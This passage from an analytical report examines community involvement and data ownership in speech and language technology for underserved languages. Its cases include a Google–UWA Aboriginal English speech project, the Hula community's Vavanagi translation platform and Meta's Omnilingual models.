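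The safeguards probably make the recordings less useful for training in some ways. A recogniser trained on conversations about fishing and cars will learn how people pronounce common words, but little of the vocabulary they need at a clinic or a bank. The screening may also remove names, since Hutchinson writes that the team deletes text mentioning people, places, dates or other cultural information that would be unsafe for others to use.

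Language software is known to handle names poorly. Rodríguez Louro (2026), in *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias*, describes typing "Boorloo", the Nyungar name for Perth, and seeing autocorrect change it to "Barolo", the Italian wine. If the screeners remove most names, Google will have to train its recognisers on those names using other sources, such as public maps. That seems a reasonable trade-off for keeping people's stories private.

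The team is collecting speech from southwest Western Australia, the Pilbara, Queensland and Alice Springs. This should capture more variation than a single site would, though the list does not include New South Wales, where the pidgin that led to Aboriginal English began.

The project follows the 2024 advice on community benefit fairly closely. All the research assistants who do fieldwork are Indigenous, and they help to design materials, manage the recording and check the results. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that median incomes are around 23% lower for Indigenous people than for other Australians, so paid work is a benefit in itself. Still, the skills the assistants gain are mostly in collecting and annotating speech. Google develops the models, so a community that wanted to build or repair a recogniser would need expertise that the project isn't designed to provide.

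### Scoring speech that has no standard spelling

A speech recogniser needs transcripts to learn from, but Aboriginal English is mainly a spoken variety and has no nationally agreed spelling. Even the name Nyungar has at least two other accepted forms, Noongar and Nyoongar. To draft transcription guidelines, the team studied 776 YouTube videos (about 111 hours) in which people mostly spoke Aboriginal English. Under the guidelines, transcribers write borrowed words as the speaker said them, add an English translation, and keep tags such as "unna" at the end of an utterance.

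The team did not ask the videos' creators how they felt about this use. It relied on YouTube's terms of service, used only public videos and did not copy or republish them. The risk to the creators was small, but a company's terms of service are a much weaker basis for using someone's speech than the consent the project seeks from its own speakers.

The spelling problem returns when the team measures a recogniser's word error rate (WER), because its output is compared with only one correct transcript. In an invented example, a person transcribes a recording as "Blak mob from Gadigal Country" and the recogniser produces "Black mob from Cadigal Country". WER counts "Black" and "Cadigal" as errors.

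| Reference | Recogniser's output | Ordinary WER | WER with accepted variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blak | Black | error | match |
| mob | mob | match | match |
| from | from | match | match |
| Gadigal | Cadigal | error | match |
| Country | Country | match | match |
| **Score** | | 2/5 = 40% | 0/5 = 0% |

The recogniser has identified every word correctly, but two of the five words count as substitutions because of their spelling, giving an error rate of 40%. Some Indigenous people deliberately use the spelling "Blak", and "Gadigal" and "Cadigal" both name a people of the Sydney region and their Country. Hutchinson and colleagues plan to add a table of commonly accepted variants to the calculation. Variant spellings would then count as the same word, and the error rate in this example would fall to zero.

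Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words wouldn't solve the problem. Writing "Cadigal" for "Gadigal" and writing "Kukatj" for "Kukatja" are both one-letter errors, but the first is harmless, while the second names an unrelated language whose traditional lands are thousands of kilometres away. Someone who knows the languages has to decide which pairs belong in the table.

The table can also hide a failure, because a recogniser that never writes "Blak" can still get a perfect score if "Blak" and "Black" always count as the same word. This failure does no harm in a voice command, because nobody reads the transcript, but in a dictated message it changes a spelling that the sender may have chosen as a statement of identity. Hutchinson and colleagues worry about this kind of harm, which they call "torque", a sociological term for the pain people feel when they are forced into a category that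 doesn't fit. They plan to ask community members how closely a transcript should match the reference. A sensible test would probably need to score messages and captions more strictly than commands.

### What speakers said in 2025

Indigenous-led interviews later provided some of the missing evidence about need. The team presented the results at the 2025 PULiiMA conference, according to *‘We gotta act white’* (Rodríguez Louro, 2025). The 2024 paper had suggested meeting communities at this kind of event.

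One speaker, Amy, asked a device to call her sister, and it started calling a former boss. Another, Tina, could not get a device to play "Bindi Bindi", a song by the Aboriginal artist Gina Williams. Many adults who speak Aboriginal English already change how they talk at work or with a doctor. The interviewees described having to do the same at home, using a "customer service voice" or "professional white voice" so that a device would understand them. Some blamed themselves for the failures, and one wondered whether a low IQ was the reason.

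Speakers also wanted devices to understand Aboriginal accents and words such as "dardy", but they warned developers that not all Aboriginal people sound the same. Lucy, 32, said she did not like presenting herself differently for a device. Her answer is relevant to the earlier question of whether speakers would rather just switch to standard English, though one person's view cannot settle it.

These interviews are better evidence of need than those for the 2024 paper because speakers were describing their own lives. Rodríguez Louro does not say how many people the team interviewed or how it found them, so the quotations show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The interviews also came too late to shape Google's goal. People asked about a device that misunderstands them will usually want it fixed, but that doesn't show whether they would have put fixing it ahead of other language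 work.

### The planned release in mid-2026

Dudley-Nicholson reported in early 2025 that Google was due to add Aboriginal English to its services in mid-2026, but warned that cultural sensitivities and a lack of reference materials could delay this. The GDG AI for Science - Australia's *Aboriginal English Voices* (2025), a notice for a talk by the three project leaders that September, still described an effort to build the dataset.

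Neither partner appears to have announced a launch, released the dataset or published recognition results by early December 2026. In August, the Language Lab's page still said the partnership "will build" its datasets, though the wording may have been out of date. Google could also have improved its recognisers without announcing it. Hutchinson and colleagues want developers of English-language technology in Australia to document whether it supports Aboriginal English. If Google did so for its own products, and published each region's error rates from before and after the project, speakers could see what difference their recordings had made.

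## Who decides what is built and who holds the data

A team can build a patient, friendly relationship with a community and still bring it a tool that doesn't suit its language, or keep everything the project produces. Such relationships also take years to build, so most communities may never be offered one. Work published since early 2024 tests Cooper and colleagues' argument on each of these points.

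### Different tools for different languages

In the 2024 essay *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird sorts the world's 7,000 or so languages by how people use them. About 500 are institutional languages, with standard spelling and widespread literacy. The other 6,500 or so are oral languages, which people use among themselves to tell stories, teach children and pass on knowledge of the land. Their speakers use a contact language with outsiders, often a local variety of English or another institutional language. Bird argues that speech recognition and machine translation suit contact languages, and that oral languages need a different approach.

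His reason is that people don't use an oral language to look things up or do business with strangers. They ask an elder. He recalls a scholar who hoped that a translation app could help a friend in Switzerland learn about traditional food from her grandmother in Nigeria. Bird asked what the app would learn from. It would need recordings of family conversations with an interpreter, in the right one of more than 20 dialects of Yoruba. Even then it would lack English words for some ingredients, and it would know nothing of what the two women had in common. The friend already mixed some Yoruba into her English and wanted to learn more, so Bird would rather build something that helps her do that. (Yoruba has millions of speakers and a standard spelling, so the example is really about the limits of translation software in family life, whatever the language.)

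Bird calls his alternative relational NLP. Its tools help people talk to and learn from one another directly, rather than through a translation app. He tried the idea in Kabulwarnamyo, a Kunwinjku-speaking community of about 50 people in Arnhem Land, in the far north of Australia. Residents already showed newcomers around to keep them safe and away from sacred sites. Bird asked eight people to take him on the same walk, with 18 stops that included a spring, a pandanus grove, the helipad and the founder's grave. At each stop he asked, in Kunwinjku or English, what something was or what they could tell him about the place, and recorded the answer. The eight tours came to about 1 hour 41 minutes.

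Afterwards Bird played back the recordings and repeated them phrase by phrase, while Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, a ranger and his main language teacher, corrected him. Bird paid the guides, and a senior elder, Dean Yibarbuk, approved the route. The recordings are private, for use only in the community, and much of what the guides say makes sense only in the place where they said it.

Bird admits that, by NLP standards, this is a tiny dataset that nobody else can check or reuse. His evidence in its favour is that everyone wanted to take part, unlike in his earlier work. *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024) describes how Bird came to Arnhem Land in 2016 hoping to collect a million words of transcribed Kunwinjku, but people failed to turn up, or made polite excuses and left. Over three years the two men's team ran six two-week workshops on language and technology, and "no-one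 ever expressed a need for machine translation". People wanted to pass on knowledge to children, young rangers and newcomers. Yibarbuk's co-authorship makes this more than an outsider's impression, but it is still the experience of a few small communities. Bird also doesn't report whether other newcomers learned anything from the tours.

Bird cites Cooper and colleagues approvingly, among work that bases research ethics on relationships. Their interviewees also stressed contact languages, and Bird and Yibarbuk name Aboriginal English as the natural target for the usual tools. By this standard, Google chose a suitable variety, though it did not ask communities first. But speakers may not want the contact language as it stands. Kamarrang asked Bird to record a tour in standard Australian English so that Kamarrang could learn to give it that way, because Aboriginal English has less prestige.

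Cooper and colleagues make choosing the goal the first step of their process, which is a good reply to the charge that they neglect what to build. Bird found out what to build in much this way, since he arrived with the wrong plan and changed it because the community wasn't interested. But he could spend years being wrong, and a company that has hired speech engineers for a two-year project probably can't. It would do well to take his advice about contact languages as a starting assumption.

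It should be no more than that, because the 6,500 oral languages are in very different states. Bird and Yibarbuk count 5,241 that children still learn and 1,437 that they don't, and their argument is about the first group. Where the last fluent speakers have died and left only tapes, there is no elder to ask, and people may most want software that searches or transcribes the tapes. Speakers of a living language may want the usual tools too, as a project in Papua New Guinea shows.

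### A platform that Hula speakers started

About 10,000 people speak Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea's Central Province. Members of a WhatsApp group about the language were discussing long-running efforts to translate the Bible when they asked whether AI could speed up the work. They would first need a large set of sentences in both English and Hula. One member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding tools to build a website for collecting them. Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) describe the website in *Vavanagi*. Bri Olewale belongs to the Hula community, and the other two authors work at the University of Melbourne.

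An administrator uploads English sentences, and volunteers translate them in writing and can add a recording. Reviewers approve each translation or return it with comments. So far, 77 translators and four reviewers have produced 12,124 sentence pairs. The first 2,000 sentences took two weeks, and reviewers approved 91% of translations on the first attempt.

The technology has cost less than $20, including the web address but not people's time or the prize money. Hula people in the towns, who tend to have more cash and fewer chances to speak the language, contribute to a pool that pays translators in the village 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, which is very little for a dataset of this size.

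The group has no translation model or speech recogniser yet, but it plans to build both, and eventually an app that translates speech at the market. The Hula speakers chose this goal themselves. Bird might warn that short sentences translated from English will teach a model little about how people actually talk in the village, and he could be right. But an outside researcher who steered the speakers away from machine translation because their language is mainly spoken would be overruling them, which Bird and Cooper et al. both want researchers to stop doing.

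Olewale and colleagues also propose a scale for comparing projects, because researchers use "community-based" for anything from a single meeting to full control. They ask four questions: who starts the project, who designs it, who runs it from day to day, and who owns and controls the data. The answer to each can be outsiders, the community or both. From the answers they derive five levels:

| Level | What the community does |
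|---|---|
| 1 | Gives its views, while outsiders do the work |
| 2 | Contributes data or feedback, while outsiders plan and control the project |
| 3 | Runs the daily work on a project that outsiders designed |
| 4 | Substantially changes the goals, methods and outputs of a project that outsiders started |
| 5 | Starts the project, makes the decisions, does the work and governs the data |

Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson put a speech collection for Khinalug at Level 2, where the answer to all four questions is outsiders. They put a dictionary of Tsuut'ina at Level 4, because outsiders started it but shared everything else with the community. They put Vavanagi at Level 5.

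The four questions are more useful than the levels. Only the definition of Level 5 mentions who governs the data, so two Level 3 projects could differ completely on ownership. If outsiders started, designed and ran a project but the community owned all the recordings, the project would have no obvious place on the scale. Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson say that the answers to the four questions tend to go together, since outsiders who start a project usually keep control of its design. This is plausible, but they compare only seven projects, including their own.

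They also graded their own work. Vavanagi's records are stored in Firebase, a Google cloud service, and a single administrator handles uploads and exports. The group can export its data and leave Google whenever it likes, so outsiders aren't in charge. But the community governs the data through only a handful of its members. The reviewers are the people who already ran the WhatsApp group, so Hula speakers who aren't online presumably have less say.

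Olewale and colleagues praise adaptable "digital shell" approaches, citing the 2024 paper and using the term as Cooper and colleagues do. Vavanagi's builder wrote it for Hula instead of adapting another community's template, so it isn't a digital shell. If someone who isn't a web developer can make a working platform for $20, communities have less need for templates from universities and companies, at least for collecting data, though training a good model is still harder.

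Cooper and colleagues wrote for researchers, and their process begins with researchers approaching "communities we wish to partner with". Because researchers start it, such a project can't be at Level 5, however well it goes. They would answer that the process is a cycle, so a community that learns to build technology in one project can start the next one itself. A team that keeps all the data has skipped the step on negotiating control.

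### Where the Aboriginal English project falls

Olewale and colleagues don't rank the Google and UWA project, though they cite the paper by Hutchinson and colleagues about it. Based on the published facts, the project fits best at Level 3, with a case for Level 4. Neither team has made this judgement, and every answer it rests on could be disputed to some extent.

| Question | Most likely answer | Why someone might disagree |
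|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | Outsiders | Glenys Collard, who co-directs it, had long argued for wider use of Aboriginal English |
| Who designed it? | Both | Google had already set the goal |
| Who runs it? | Both | Indigenous staff do the fieldwork, but Google builds the models |
| Who governs the data? | Outsiders | The Indigenous advisory committee may be able to hold recordings back |

Most of the dispute is about who counts as the community. Collard speaks Aboriginal English, but she directs the project from a university. If she counts as a member of the community, it helped design the project, and she and her colleagues changed the project's methods a good deal. If she counts as university staff, two institutions designed the project and took advice. The problem hardly arises with Hula, because most of its speakers have ties to one place and one online group, while Aboriginal English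 has speakers all over Australia.

The project follows much of Cooper and colleagues' advice, but UWA owns the recordings and Google owns the models, so outsiders still hold most of the long-term power.

### Models that cover 1,600 languages

While UWA was recording speech in four regions of Australia, Meta was building speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no recogniser had covered before (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025). *Omnilingual ASR*, which presents them, also cites Cooper and colleagues with approval, as an example of how to collaborate with communities. The 2024 paper's advice on process therefore has support from both a linguist who thinks most languages don't need speech recognition and a company that has built it for as many as it could, even though they disagree about what the process is for.

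Meta combined public datasets, its own collections and recordings from partners such as Mozilla's Common Voice, a volunteer project. It also commissioned new speech, aiming for 10 hours from 10 speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages. Contractors and local organisations found and paid the speakers. Speakers chose from more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances, and could skip any they disliked. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing how the local birds nest. Meta has released the models and the commissioned recordings for anyone to use.

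These speakers had considerable freedom over what to talk about, while Meta chose the goal, the design and the open release. Keren and colleagues recognise that payment doesn't resolve every concern, since some people may feel financial pressure to contribute and some communities would rather volunteer.

For text, Meta needed to ask even less. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a system that translates from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, with widely varying quality. They commissioned some new translations and used web pages, PDFs and dictionaries, but the Bible gave them matched sentences in the most languages, because it has been translated so widely and its numbered verses are easy to line up. They warn that a model trained to write like the Bible will sound very unnatural. They also call these languages "underserved", much as Cooper and colleagues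 do, so the new word has spread to work in which the company still decides what the service will be.

The case for covering many languages is still strong. Most of the 1,600 languages have no one like Collard or Olewale to start a project, and their speakers would otherwise wait a long time. Keren and colleagues argue that leaving a language out is also a decision, one that keeps oral archives unsearchable and pushes young people towards languages that work on their phones. Adding a language to a shared model also takes little extra work. Given a few transcribed recordings, their system can attempt a language it wasn't trained on, though less accurately than one it was. If local work in each language took the extra year that Bird estimated for a PhD in Australia, preparing for 1,600 languages would take 1,600 researcher-years.

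One advantage of local work that a bigger model can't easily supply is people who can tell when something is wrong. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, point out that developers of such models are unlikely to know most of the languages in them. Seven of the paper's 15 authors worked at Google, and one of the 15, Ben Hutchinson, also co-wrote the paper this report covers. Meta ran into the problem when it asked a second contractor to examine samples in 206 languages and found recordings or transcripts with the wrong language label in 20 of them.

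Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that rules which keep ownership with communities limit how fast datasets can grow, because they take significant time and trust to set up. Marivate is an experienced practitioner, but the survey, which draws mainly on work in Africa, doesn't measure the delay. Vavanagi's translators got through 2,000 sentences in a fortnight under rules that the community had made, because they already knew and trusted the people running the project. This suggests that the delay depends on who is asking, and much of the time Marivate describes may be what outsiders need to earn that trust.

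Marivate recommends "slow AI", which means building one carefully checked dataset that a community owns and needs, even if it never appears on a global leaderboard. But Marivate, like Keren and colleagues, also worries that researchers will find the ethics so daunting that they give up on these languages. The two camps also overlap in practice. Meta helped fund African Next Voices, a large speech project for African languages, and Marivate led the team that produced its South African dataset.

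Broad models and local work can also improve each other. Keren and colleagues took 11 languages with five to ten hours of recordings each and gave their general models extra training on one language at a time. For Igo, a language of Togo, this cut the smallest model's character error rate (like word error rate, but counting letters) from 44% to 19%. Meta's largest general model, more than 20 times the size, had an error rate of 24%. The small specialised models did better than the largest general model in six of the 11 languages. The extra training took about an hour on 32 graphics processors, which a village won't have but a university could lend or rent. A community with ten good hours of recorded speech could therefore adapt a small Meta model to recognise its language better than Meta's largest general model does.

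### What each kind of power allows

When a community is only consulted, the people running the project can ignore what it says. A community that shares in the design has more influence. In the Aboriginal English project, this influence let Collard and her colleagues replace unstructured yarning with safer conversations, a change that outsiders might not have known to make. But it mostly ends once the design is settled, and it doesn't give anyone the right to refuse a new use of the recordings five years later.

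Because the Hula group owns its sentences, it can refuse a company that wants them, charge for them, or take them to another developer if the first one disappoints. Whoever negotiates for a community should ask about each of these powers separately, because a partner may hold many meetings and workshops without giving the community any lasting control. If there is time to negotiate only one clause, it should probably be the one on who can license the data.

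Ownership covers only the data that a community holds. A community could own every recording it has made and still have no say over a Bible translation that is already online, which may be enough for a company to add the community's language to a model. Owning the data also does not mean owning a model trained on it, as the Google agreement shows.

Open models make up for some of this. A community can run its own copy of Meta's recogniser and improve it with private recordings without asking Meta's permission. Everybody else can do the same, and Keren and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the technology for surveillance. A community that objects cannot recall a model that anyone can download.
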